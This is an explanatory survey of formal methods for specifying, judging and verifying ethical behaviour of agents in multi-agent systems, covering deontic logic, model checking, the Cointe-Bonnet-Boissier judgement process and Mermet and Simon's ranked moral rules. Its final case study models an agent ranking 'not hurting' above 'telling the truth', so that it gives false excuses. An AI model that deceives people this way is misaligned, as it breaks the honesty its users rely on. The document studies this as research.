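# Formal frameworks for judging and verifying the morality of agents in multi-agent systems

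## Agents, moral theories and formal verification

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computer systems behave ethically, using standards from moral philosophy and methods from computer science. In one branch, researchers express moral theories as logic, programs or mathematical models of decisions. A machine can then calculate whether an act is right, and people can prove, before they switch the machine on, that it will follow a stated set of rules. The examples tend to come from hospitals, driving and aviation, where a machine's mistake could injure someone.

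These researchers favor proof because it also covers situations that nobody tested. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) argued in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that a robot may pass every trial and still do harm on the next occasion. But a proof shows only that a description of the machine satisfies a specification, which is the formal statement of what the machine must do. If the specification is morally bad, a machine proven to obey it will behave badly. Drechsler and Plump (2026) acknowledge in *Formal Raising* that their own system's guarantees hold only relative to the chosen specification and model of the world.

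### Agents, alone and in company

In engineering, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve goals. Some philosophers also require an agent to have intentional mental states, as in Kenneth Himma's definition, quoted in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020). Formal work does not need to settle this dispute, because a proof about a robot's behaviour requires only a description of what the robot does in each circumstance.

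Many of the frameworks concern BDI agents, whose programmers write beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit items in the program. A belief is a stored statement about the world ("the corridor is clear"), a desire is a state the agent should bring about, and an intention is a plan it has adopted. Because these items are explicit, a person or another program can read off why the agent acted. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a tool, Agent Java PathFinder, that searches the program the agent will actually run and checks statements such as "the agent will eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". This statement is about the agent's belief, so it could be true even if a faulty sensor made that belief false.

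A multi-agent system consists of several agents, artificial or human, whose actions affect one another, so outcomes depend on what the agents do together. Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate this with two robots in an intensive care unit. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient in extreme pain. R1could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay a costly painkiller to save the hospital money. The best outcome requires both robots to refrain. The researchers check whether this outcome provably follows from each of four candidate ethical codes. A decent code that binds only R2 fails because R2 delivers the painkiller but nothing stops R1. Only the code that forbids both acts passes, so inspecting R2 alone could not show whether the ward was safe. Even this proof assumes that the robots meet their strictest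 obligations, and Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the humans who work beside them will sometimes fail to meet theirs.

Agents may also hold different values. Two robots can follow different moral theories, or the same theory with different rules. Of the 48 ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, about half allowed for such diversity, and the rest assumed a single ethical outlook.

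### Moral theories and double effect

Philosophers usually sort moral theories into three families. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate them with a woman who helps an elderly man whom teenagers are harassing on the subway. A consequentialist judges acts by their outcomes, and approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist judges acts by rules and duties, and approves because people have a duty to help those in distress. A virtue ethicist looks at the character an act displays, here benevolence and courage.

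All three theories lead to the same verdict about the subway, but programs based on them need different data. A consequentialist program needs a forecast of outcomes and a scale for comparing them. A deontological program needs rules and sometimes the agent's intentions, because for a follower of Kant, a man who means to mislead a colleague but tells her the truth by mistake has still acted wrongly. Virtue ethics is hard to program because a single act seldom reveals an agent's character, and Tolmeijer and colleagues found no machine that used virtue ethics alone.

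Formal work also needs some narrower terms. A moral rule states that a kind of act or state is good or bad in a given context, for instance that lying to a patient is bad. An ethical principle is a procedure for deciding what is right when moral rules, desires and abilities conflict. An ethical policy is a set of rules or concerns ranked by how serious it is to violate each.

One ethical principle recurs so often that it needs stating in full. The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, and it concerns acts that have both a good and a bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional versions, which come to this. The act is permissible if:

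1. the act in itself is good, or at least morally neutral;
2. the agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one, though the agent may foresee it;
3. the bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about;
4. the good effect is weighty enough to justify the bad one.

A pilot who bombs a military target and foresees civilian deaths may satisfy all four conditions. A pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's will fails the second and third, even if the number of deaths is the same. An unintended harm can still be impermissible, though people sometimes reduce the doctrine to the second condition. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Even if the doctor wants only to relieve the pain, the act is plainly wrong because the benefit is far too small.

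Distinguishing a means from a side effect is harder. Some harms are so closely tied to the agent's means that it is hard to deny that the agent intends them, and philosophers have no settled test for these cases. Joshua Knobe's experiments also found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. This is a concern for any program that computes double effect, whether from the wording above or from the formal conditions on causes and utilities that replace it. The program takes a list of intended effects as input, and the person who writes the list may count an effect as intended because they already disapprove of it.

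### How much of the ethics sits in the machine

The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguished machines by how far they handle ethical matters themselves. An ethical impact agent, such as a digital watch that may make its owner punctual, merely has ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent is designed to be safe or secure, like a cash machine that checks the available funds and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also does this, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor had already accepted that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree.

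The formal frameworks mostly aim at explicit ethical agents. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, interpret Moor's top category as agents that can decide their own criteria of right and wrong. Explicit agents cannot do this, so in their view whoever develops or deploys one is responsible for making sure that its reasoning is ethical.

Systems also differ in where their ethics comes from. In a top-down approach, people choose a theory or a set of rules and translate it into a program. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or rewards. A hybrid might learn how much people value various outcomes and then apply a fixed theory to those values. Top-down systems are generally easier to verify because their rules are explicit. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, doubt that learning spares the designer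 a choice of theory. Somebody still decides which features of the data the system uses, and a designer who records the consequences of acts but not the motives has already favoured theories that judge acts by their consequences.

### Choosing, judging and proving

Discussions of "ethical machines" conflate three tasks that need different tools: choosing an act, judging an act, and proving that an agent will always choose acts of a certain kind. An agent can choose only from the options open to it, but it can judge another agent's act or one already in the past. A program can judge an act unacceptable without having a better one to offer. If it must choose, it may have to take the least bad of several unacceptable options. Proving that an agent will always choose acts of a certain kind requires covering every situation that the model of the agent allows.

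More than half of the work that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had only an informal evaluation or none, and the rest was split about evenly between tests and proofs.

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. A hypothetical agent, a robot that brings medicine to a patient's room, can illustrate the two main methods.

| State | What is true there | Possible next states |
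|---|---|---|
| Dock | The robot is parked | Door |
| Door | The robot has asked to come in | Door (no answer yet), Room (yes), Desk (no) |
| Room | The robot is inside and the patient has agreed | Dock |
| Desk | The robot tells a nurse that it did not deliver | Dock |

Suppose the specification has two parts. The first is that, always, if the robot is in the room then the patient has agreed. Logicians write "always" as a box:

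$$\Box(\textit{in room} \rightarrow \textit{agreed})$$

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state or run of a model for a violation. Here the search starts at Dock and follows the arrows. It finds four states. The robot is in the room in only one of them, and the patient has agreed in that state, so the property holds. If a programmer had added a shortcut from the dock straight into the room, the search would have reached a fifth state, where the robot is inside without the patient's agreement, and the property would have failed.

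The second part is that whenever the robot has asked, it eventually either enters the room or goes to the desk. A diamond stands for "eventually":

$$\Box(\textit{asked} \rightarrow \Diamond(\textit{in room} \lor \textit{at desk}))$$

This property fails because the patient may never answer, in which case the run Dock, Door, Door, Door continues forever. A model checker returns that run as a counterexample, so the programmer can see what to repair. If the robot goes to the desk after three unanswered requests, every run leaves the door and the property holds. The property still sets no deadline, because "eventually" may mean in a minute or in a month.

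Theorem proving derives the property from axioms and a description of the system. In the robot's description, it starts outside the room, enters only on a "yes", and leaves after each delivery. The first property holds at the start because the robot is outside. Suppose it holds now. After the next step, the robot is either outside or has just entered on a "yes". The property holds in both cases, so by induction it always holds. The argument does not depend on the number of rooms, so the same proof would work for a hospital of any size, whereas a search has to visit more states with each added room. However, somebody often has to find the argument and guide the software through it. Dennis and Fisher write the two results as $M \models \varphi$ (property $\varphi$ holds in the model $M$) and $\vdash \psi_S \Rightarrow \varphi$ (property $\varphi$ follows from the description $\psi_S$ of the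 system).

### Whether the specification is right

The repaired robot has a fault that neither method can detect. If a patient has collapsed and cannot answer, the robot asks three times, stays out and goes to the desk, exactly as specified. Checking that the specification matches what people want is a separate task, called validation. Those people may disagree. Charisi and colleagues count designers, users and regulators among those with requirements to add.

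Dennis and Fisher describe a real case of the same kind. They built a smart-home reasoner based on the doctrine of double effect and gave it a scenario with a fire at night. They expected it to turn on the lights, so that people could see, and start an evacuation. They had given people's safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, to represent resource use. The program ruled out the evacuation because the lights being on counted as a bad effect, and people needed the lights to see their way out. This made a bad effect the means to a good one, which the third condition forbids. The program had applied the doctrine as written, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem. They could not agree on a repair at first, but now lean towards treating resource use as a further consequence of the lights, which takes the bad effect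 off the causal path to the exit.

They conclude that approval by the people concerned is not enough, and that researchers should also verify behaviour in concrete scenarios, for instance that the house always attempts an evacuation in a fire, day or night. This seems right, though it only helps with scenarios that somebody has thought of and that have a clear right answer.

A system can also pass verification against rules that nobody endorses, because verification doesn't test whether the rules are good. Dennis and Fisher recount an experiment that used Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics as the specification. The laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers used the laws as a test code, knowing their shortcomings. The model checker went through every way of ranking two or three candidate tasks under the laws.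 It proved that the robot picked a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or the second.

One way to validate a machine's moral choices is to compare them with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes such an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers match. But ethicists disagree among themselves, and Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that majority opinion is no safer a standard, since slavery once had wide support.

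### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic adds operators for what ought to happen, whereas "always" and "eventually" describe what does happen. $O\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is obligatory, and the other two operators are defined from it. $\varphi$ is forbidden if its negation is obligatory ($F\varphi = O\neg\varphi$), and permitted if its negation is not obligatory ($P\varphi = \neg O\neg\varphi$). The standard system also has the axiom $O\varphi \rightarrow \neg O\neg\varphi$, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. This rules out genuine moral dilemmas by definition. The system also produces paradoxes about what people ought to do once they have broken a duty.

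It also doesn't represent agents. "It ought to be the case that the patient gets the painkiller" doesn't specify who should provide it. For the two hospital robots, Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by John Horty with one operator for "agent $\alpha$ sees to it that $\varphi$" and another for "$\alpha$ ought to see to it that $\varphi$". They wanted proofs that robots take only permitted actions and that they perform all obligatory ones, except in cases of ties and conflicts.

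Work of this kind took shape around 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics. In one of the published symposium papers (AAAI, 2005), Arkoudas and colleagues implemented Horty's deontic logic in software that checks proofs. At the same meeting, Thomas Powers suggested in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) that a machine could use a consistency test in the spirit of Kant to sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory ones. Researchers began verifying complete agent programs against ethical requirements about ten years later, and in 2017 Charisi and colleagues still described this work as having only recently begun. Logic remained the most common technique in the survey of 2020, where only about a tenth of the work relied purely on learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024)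 later reported a rise in studies of agents that learn from rewards. Work based on logic has also continued. Drechsler and Plump describe a recent study by Priya and Rao, who combined deontic with temporal operators and used automated theorem proving to check fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend.

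## Judging one's own acts and those of others

An agent that shares a hospital ward or a market with other agents may need to judge them as well as itself, for instance before it hands over a task or private data. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) proposed one procedure for both. An agent runs it on its own situation to determine which acts are right. To judge another agent, it runs the procedure with whatever it knows of that agent's beliefs and values, then checks whether the other agent's act is among those the procedure finds right.

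The ethical judgement process lets BDI agents judge their own acts and those of others. It covers single acts, not long plans. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) report in *Ethics and autonomous agents* that it came out of ETHICAA, a French research project whose members also looked for ways to prove that agents follow ethical rules.

### The good and the right

The process separates a theory of the good from a theory of the right. A theory of the good consists of moral values and rules, and classifies acts as good or bad. A theory of the right identifies the acceptable act when morals, desires and abilities conflict. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple from a supermarket. Most theories of the good classify stealing as bad, but many people would accept that the orphan acted rightly.

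A revised version, *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), adds that an act is right only relative to the other acts available. If the orphan could get the apple honestly, stealing it would no longer be right, though it would be just as bad as before. This makes judging others harder, because a judge who doesn't know what else the orphan could have done cannot tell whether the theft was right.

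### From perception to a right act

The process has four steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The state of the world | Beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ |
| Evaluation | Beliefs, desires, known actions $A$ | Desirable actions $A_d$ and feasible actions $A_c$ |
| Goodness | Beliefs, desires, actions, value supports, moral rules | Moral actions $A_m$ |
| Rightness | Desirable, feasible and moral actions, ethical principles, an order of preference over the principles | Right actions $A_r$ |

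The agent stores each action with its conditions and consequences. An action is feasible if the agent believes its conditions hold, and desirable if the agent wants the action itself or one of its consequences. The goodness step does not depend on feasibility or desirability, so saving the world can be a moral action for an agent that has no way to do it.

The goodness step uses two kinds of knowledge. A value support links an action in a certain situation to a moral value that it promotes. This one states that giving to a poor agent $\alpha$ is generous:

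$$\langle\langle \textit{give}(\alpha), \{\textit{poor}(\alpha)\}\rangle, \textit{generosity}\rangle$$

A value can have several supports. Honesty, for example, might cover both not saying what one disbelieves and correcting someone who believes something false.

A moral rule then attaches a verdict to an action or to a value, again in a certain situation. Two examples are "killing a human is immoral" and "being honest with a liar is quite good":

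$$\langle\{\textit{human}(\alpha)\}, \langle\textit{kill}(\alpha), \_\rangle, \textit{immoral}\rangle$$

$$\langle\{\textit{liar}(\alpha)\}, \langle\_, \textit{honesty}\rangle, \textit{quite good}\rangle$$

The blank means "any". Because a rule can mention either actions or values, a programmer can write a professional code as a list of specific duties, or virtue ethics as general rules such as "being generous is good". All agents use the same value names and scale of verdicts, but each can have its own supports and rules. Two agents may therefore agree that generosity is good but disagree about which acts are generous.

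In the rightness step, an ethical principle is a function that takes an act and the agent's beliefs, desires and morals, and returns true or false. A single principle often returns true for several acts, which Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma. They give the agent several principles, ranked by preference, to resolve such dilemmas.

### To tell the truth, lie or refuse

Their worked example comes from Benjamin Constant, who devised it as an objection to Kant's ban on lying. Agent A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is, and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and B wants to avoid trouble with C. B knows three principles:

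- Motivation: do an act if it is possible and at least one moral rule or desire favours it.
- Prohibition: avoid an act if at least one moral rule forbids it.
- Double effect: do an act only if it meets the four conditions of that doctrine.

B ranks double effect highest, then prohibition, then motivation. The acts fare as follows.

| Act | Double effect | Prohibition | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
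| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | fails | fails | passes |
| Refuse | passes | passes | passes |

B compares the acts lexicographically, by the highest-ranked principle first and by the next one only if there is a tie. Lying fails double effect, so B rules it out. Telling the truth and refusing both pass it, so B turns to prohibition. Only refusal passes prohibition, so refusal is the right act. Without the tie-break, B would face a dilemma between refusing and telling the truth.

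Cointe and colleagues stipulate the entries in this table rather than computing them with a program. A reader can check the entries for motivation and prohibition against B's desires and rules, since telling the truth helps a murderer and the alternative is to lie. The entries for double effect are harder to reconstruct. Telling the truth passes only if B's reason for doing so, that C would otherwise kill B, is weighty enough to justify A's death. Whether it is weighty enough is the whole moral question, and the example contains no weights, causes or intentions from which a program could answer it.

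Refusal passes all three principles, so it would be the best choice however the principles are ranked. If B could not refuse, B should tell C where A is, again under any ranking, because the table shows that telling the truth passes double effect, lying does not, and the two have the same results on the other principles. Constant, by contrast, used the case to argue that B may lie.

The 2017 version drops double effect and keeps the other two principles, with motivation ranked first. It also states explicitly that C will kill B instead of A if B refuses. All three acts pass motivation but only refusal passes prohibition, so refusal is now the right act, even though it gets B killed. B's rule in this version forbids endangering *others*, so B's own death counts only as a frustrated desire. If B could not refuse, telling the truth and lying would tie. The model can represent both versions equally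 well, and its moral conclusions depend on the rules and table entries that its user supplies.

### Three grades of judgement

When an agent judges another, the result depends on whose information it uses. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three grades.

In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did. The judge uses its own beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles, and in effect asks what it would have done itself.

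In a partially informed judgement, the judge replaces some of its own information with the other agent's. If it knows the other agent's beliefs and desires, it can apply its own morals to them. If it knows the other agent's moral rules, it can use those instead, as when a layperson judges a physician by the medical code. If it knows the other agent's principles and their ranking, it can see how that agent reconciles morals with desires and predict how that agent would judge the judge itself.

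In a fully informed judgement, the judge has all of this and reruns the other agent's entire reasoning. This is useful for checking whether an agent follows its publicly declared ethics, but not for checking whether that ethics is good.

At every grade, the judge can decide whether the act is moral (belongs to $A_m$) and whether it is rightful (belongs to $A_r$). The act may be one without being the other.

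### Robin Hood judges Little John

To illustrate the process, Cointe and colleagues wrote a small program in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the consistent sets of conclusions that rules with exceptions allow. Its main agent, Robin Hood, can give, steal, tax, court or wait. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. Under his moral rule, an act is moral if it is generous and its recipient is poor, and he believes that only Paul is poor.

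Robin Hood has six principles. The highest, perfAct, approves acts that are possible, moral and desirable, and neither immoral nor undesirable. Next comes dutNR, for acts that are possible, moral and not undesirable, and then desNR, for acts that are possible, desirable and not immoral. Of the three lower principles, only the permissive nR matters below. The program's results for five of the acts are these:

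| Act | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | nR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | no | yes |
| Steal from Prince John | no | no | yes | yes |
| Court Marian | no | no | yes | yes |
| Give to Peter | no | no | no | yes |
| Wait | no | no | no | yes |

No act is perfect, because Robin Hood has no desire to give and no moral reason to steal or to court. Giving to Paul is the only act that satisfies dutNR, so it is the only right act.

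Little John gives money to Peter, and Robin Hood makes a blind judgment of him. Robin Hood's list of right acts has only one entry, which is not the gift to Peter, so the program concludes that Little John is unethical. Robin Hood believes that Peter is rich and is willing to rob him.

Little John, however, believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Cointe and colleagues replace Robin Hood's beliefs with these, the gift to Peter satisfies dutNR and Robin Hood judges Little John ethical. Robin Hood's morals are the same in both runs, and the two agents disagreed only about who was poor.

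This seems right for an honest mistake, but the program would also excuse a careless one, because it doesn't represent whether Little John had good grounds for his belief or should have checked it.

### What "unethical" means in the program

Little John's gift broke none of Robin Hood's moral rules and satisfies nR, but it was not the best act Robin Hood could think of. The program labels an agent unethical whenever none of its acts is among the judge's own best acts, so it gives the same label for a misdirected present as for a murder. People usually distinguish between what is wrong and what is merely less than ideal, but this program does not. The general model allows slightly finer judgments, since a judge can also ask whether an act was moral, and the scale of moral verdicts can have many grades. But Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no degrees of rightness, desire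 or capability, and they leave measuring how far an act falls short to future work.

A blind judge also applies its own desires when judging others. If nobody in the program were poor, no act would satisfy dutNR, and Robin Hood's right acts would be those that satisfy desNR, namely stealing from the rich and courting Marian. If Little John then spent the day waiting quietly, Robin Hood would judge him unethical. An agent can reasonably consider its desires when choosing its own acts, but they are a much less reasonable standard for judging someone else's, which is a drawback of using one procedure for both.

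The published code has two smaller faults. First, it classifies an agent as ethical if *any* one of its recorded acts is on the judge's list, so Little John would pass even if he gave to Paul and later robbed him. Second, it omits the lexicographic tie-break. It finds the highest principle that any act satisfies and returns every act that satisfies it, so in Constant's case it would return both telling the truth and refusing. A programmer could repair both faults in a few lines, but representing degrees of wrongness would need principles that return more than true or false.

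### Traders with scruples

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier next applied the process to a simulated stock market in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*. The agents judged only their own trades. Two ethical agents traded alongside eight agents that sought only profit, and random traders supplied background activity. Each agent started with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros.

The ethical agents valued the environment. They believed that Legrand, a maker of electrical equipment, had an environmental label, which made trading its shares moral. EDF, the French energy company, runs nuclear power stations. The settings treated trading in nuclear producers as good for fighting climate change but bad for promoting renewable energy, so trading EDF shares was both moral and immoral. All the agents' principles excluded immoral acts, so they ruled out any trade that was immoral in one respect,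 whatever its benefits.

The 2017 article reports a larger version with ten ethical agents, ten agents without ethics and fifty random traders. Over ten thirty-minute runs, the ethical agents never traded EDF, and just under half of their trades were in Legrand, compared with a third if they had split their trades evenly among the three remaining stocks. The article gives no matching figure for the agents without ethics, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference for Legrand came from morals rather than its price movements.

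The refusal to trade EDF covered selling as well as buying, so an agent that received EDF shares at the start had to keep them, even though many environmentalist investors would want to sell. The agents did what their settings required, as did the smart-home reasoner that would not evacuate a burning house, but in both cases the settings were not quite what people would want.

Cointe and colleagues explain the remaining trades as profitable ones that the agents made when nothing more ethical was available. The selection rule, as printed, does not guarantee this, because a rival act excludes a plain profitable trade only if the rival both satisfies a higher principle and fails the principle that the plain trade satisfies. A desirable Legrand trade satisfies both principles, so it does not exclude the plain trade, and the agents could have made plain trades while more ethical ones were available.

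The experiment shows that a few explicit values and rules can steer an agent in a working market. Cointe and colleagues leave open how much profit the agent loses by following these values and rules, because their trading strategy was too simple to answer that question.

### From single verdicts to trust

A single act is weak evidence about an agent, especially when the judge is blind. In *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), the judge therefore observes an agent over a period and builds an image of it, which is a belief about how well its conduct fits a given ethics. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full.

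The judge runs the judgement process on each act it observes. Let $EC$ be all the acts it has judged and $EC^+$ those that it found right. The score is the weighted share of right acts:

$$\frac{\sum_{\alpha \in EC^+} \textit{weight}(\alpha)}{\sum_{\alpha \in EC} \textit{weight}(\alpha)}$$

The weights might reflect how recent an act was or how serious its consequences were. The judge then labels the score, which in the simulation is "improper" below 0.4, "congruent" at 0.6 or above, and "neutral" in between. Once the image reaches a threshold, the judge adds the belief that it can trust the agent.

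A judge has one ethical image of each agent but can have several moral images, each for a different set of rules. It might trust a trader to be honest but not to care about the environment. These images also provide some of the gradation that the Robin Hood program lacks, though only for an agent's record of conduct, since each act still counts as either right or not.

The settings can make a judge more lenient. Suppose a trader makes four trades that the judge finds wrong and then two that it finds right. With equal weights, the score is 2/6, or 0.33, which is improper. If each of the two recent trades counts four times as much as an old one, the score is 8/12, or 0.67, which is congruent. Boissier and colleagues describe heavy weights on recent acts as a form of forgiveness. They describe using a low moral threshold until the judge has enough observations as a form of tolerance. Judging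 and trusting are also acts, so an agent can have moral rules about them, such as "it is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness".

Agents can then use this trust when deciding how to act. A programmer can specify that delegating a task is responsible only when the agent trusts the delegate, or write a rule that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent known to be honest. In *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique* (2021), other researchers have judging agents give such verdicts as feedback to agents that learn.

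To test the images, Boissier and colleagues created three groups of ethical traders with three different theories of the good, added random traders, and followed the scores that one ethical agent, the judge, gave to the rest. Agents that shared the judge's ethics kept similar scores to one another. The scores of most other agents slowly converged to values that depended on their behavior. Some random traders stayed at exactly 0 or 1 throughout, because each had to trade a particular asset and the judge either never or always approved of trading it.

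A trader that places orders at random can thus earn a perfect ethical score by being assigned to the right stock. Boissier and colleagues note that their model evaluates only conduct and does not try to infer intentions. Judging conduct alone may be enough to predict what an agent will do next in the same job, but it would be a poor basis for giving the agent a different job. The experiment also tracked only how images form, not whether agents that act on this trust cooperate better than agents that ignore it.

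Images don't remove the problem Little John faced. Boissier and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a low score why a judge disapproves. The two agents may differ in their morals, their principles or just their beliefs about the facts. More observations of the same kind won't help if the judge misreads the situation every time. For example, as long as Robin Hood believes that Peter is rich, each new gift to Peter lowers Little John's score.

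Boissier and colleagues think that designers cannot count on agents to tell one another what they believe and value, and that agents must mostly infer one another's ethics from behaviour. The same behaviour often fits several sets of rules. In one of their examples, Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor, while Friar Tuck thinks all stealing immoral. Someone who saw either of them leave the poor alone could not tell which rule he was following without also seeing whether he would steal from the rich. An agent that did announce its ethics might also be lying, and the judgement process cannot check. Fully informed judgement is therefore realistic mainly where one organisation runs all the agents or can inspect their programs.

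### Choosing whom to work with

Trust helps one agent decide about another, but when several agents have to divide themselves into teams, each agent's choice affects the others. Boissier and colleagues model this case with hedonic games, mathematical models in which each agent ranks the teams it could belong to. The usual aim is to find a stable division, in which no agent both wants to leave its team and is able to. Standard models apply one definition of stability to every agent. Boissier and colleagues let each agent have its own, since agents may disagree about when it is acceptable to leave a team, and use these individual definitions to model liberty, altruism and hedonism.

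One example has three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a team and agent 3 is alone, although all three would prefer to be in one team. Agent 1 will move to any group that it prefers and that will accept it, but it would rather stay than be alone or join agent 3. Agent 2 would rather be alone than with only agent 1, but it leaves only if its teammate does not object, and agent 1 would object because it would be worse off. Agent 3 could join the other two, who would both welcome it, but it stays alone because it accepts any arrangement that is no worse for it than being alone.

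## Proving that an agent respects ranked moral rules

An observer who sees only what Little John does may never find out which rules he follows, but someone who has his program can try to prove what he will do in every situation it covers. Mermet and Simon (2016), two other members of the ETHICAA project, proposed a method for this in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*. A developer could use it to build an agent that follows a given ethics, or to check an agent that someone else built without ethics in mind.

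Verification tools usually check whether a property always holds. Moral rules sometimes require incompatible things, so no one can prove that an agent always follows all of them. Mermet and Simon therefore use a ranking of the rules to rewrite them as conditions that an agent can always meet.

### Goal trees and proof obligations

The method builds on GDT4MAS, a language and proof system that Mermet and Simon had already designed for multi-agent systems in general. A programmer describes an agent's behaviour as a tree of goals. Each goal has a satisfaction condition, a formula that holds if the agent succeeds. The agent pursues the goal through either a single action or a plan made of subgoals. In one example, the goal is to light a room. The agent first tries to enter, because a sensor should then switch on the lamp, and it uses the switch if that doesn't work. A goal that can fail also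 has a formula for what holds after a failure. For instance, if an agent fails to open a door, it is still where it was.

The agent and its environment also have invariants, which are properties that must hold in every state. From all this, software generates proof obligations, the formulas that somebody must prove to establish that the agent is correct. Mermet, Simon and colleagues, in *Specifying, Verifying and Implementing a MAS*, give a small example. The invariant is that $x$ is a natural number, the goal is to turn $x$ into $2x+2$, and the plan is to add 1 and then double the result. The obligation is:

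$$x \in \mathbb{N} \Rightarrow \big((x_{tmp} = x+1 \land x' = 2x_{tmp}) \Rightarrow (x' = 2x+2 \land x' \in \mathbb{N})\big)$$

Here $x_{tmp}$ is the value between the two steps and $x'$ is the value at the end. Since $2(x+1) = 2x+2$, the plan achieves the goal and preserves the invariant.

Each proof obligation covers only a small part of the tree, so a programmer who changes one branch does not have to prove everything again. Once the tree is complete, the programmer only needs to check the invariant for the goals at its tips, where the agent acts. The rest follows by the same induction as for the medicine robot. Software can then translate the tree into Java, so nobody has to rewrite the verified design by hand.

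### Turning two rules into one invariant

For Mermet and Simon, a moral rule states which values a variable may take in a given context. In their example of a self-driving car, a rule of caution limits its speed to 30 km/h on ice, and a rule of respect for other drivers requires at least 80 km/h on a motorway. The car cannot obey both rules on an icy motorway.

An ethical rule then ranks the moral rules, and the ranking may depend on the circumstances. Such a rule is much narrower than the ethical principles of Cointe and colleagues, which could also involve desires or the doctrine of double effect. One ethical rule always puts caution first. Bonnet, Mermet and Simon (2017), in *Vérification formelle du respect de valeurs morales dans les SMA*, suggest another, which reverses the order when the car is heading to an emergency department.

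Suppose that rule 1 outranks rule 2 under condition $c$. Rule 1 applies in context $w_1$ and restricts variable $V$ to the set $S_1$, and rule 2 does the same with $w_2$ and $S_2$. The transformation generates three conditions:

| Condition | Formula | The car, with caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | $c \rightarrow (w_1 \rightarrow V \in S_1)$ | On ice, drive at 30 or less |
| Fallback | $c \rightarrow (\neg w_1 \rightarrow (w_2 \rightarrow V \in S_2))$ | On a motorway without ice, drive at 80 or more |
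| Overlap | $(c \land w_1 \land w_2) \rightarrow (S_1 \cap S_2 \neq \emptyset \rightarrow V \in S_1 \cap S_2)$ | No effect, because no speed satisfies both rules |

If the motorway minimum were 20 km/h, the overlap condition would require a speed between 20 and 30 km/h on ice. Under the ranking, the car may therefore break the lower rule only when it cannot obey both.

In a report from the ETHICAA project, Boissier and colleagues apply the same transformation to a runaway trolley problem. The higher-ranked rule requires the agent to switch tracks if more people are on the trolley's current track than on the other. The lower-ranked rule requires it to do nothing if anyone is on the other track. With five people on the current track and one on the other, the agent must switch. With one person on each track, the higher-ranked rule doesn't apply, so the fallback condition requires the agent to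 do nothing.

A careless ranking can make the invariant require or allow dangerous driving. If respect comes first on the way to the emergency department, the invariant requires the car to drive at 80 km/h or more on ice with a patient on board. Every formula also begins with $c$, so neither moral rule applies in situations the ranking doesn't cover. If the ranking covered only emergency trips, the car could drive at 100 km/h on ice the rest of the time.

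### An excuse for missing a meeting

The main case study has three agents who are looking for a meeting date. A proposes a date that doesn't suit C, and C must give A and B a reason. There are four possible reasons:

| Reason | Content | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | C has a date with A's wife | A |
| r2 | C is ill | Nobody |
| r3 | A is bad at organising meetings | A |
| r4 | C had an accident with the car that B lent C | B |

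C has two moral rules, not to hurt the listener and to tell the truth, and always ranks not hurting first. Both rules apply in every situation, so the fallback condition never comes into play. Let $t$ be the true reason and $a$ the answer that C gives to A. The priority and overlap conditions become:

$$a \in \{r2, r4\}$$

$$\{r2, r4\} \cap \{t\} \neq \emptyset \;\rightarrow\; a \in \{r2, r4\} \cap \{t\}$$

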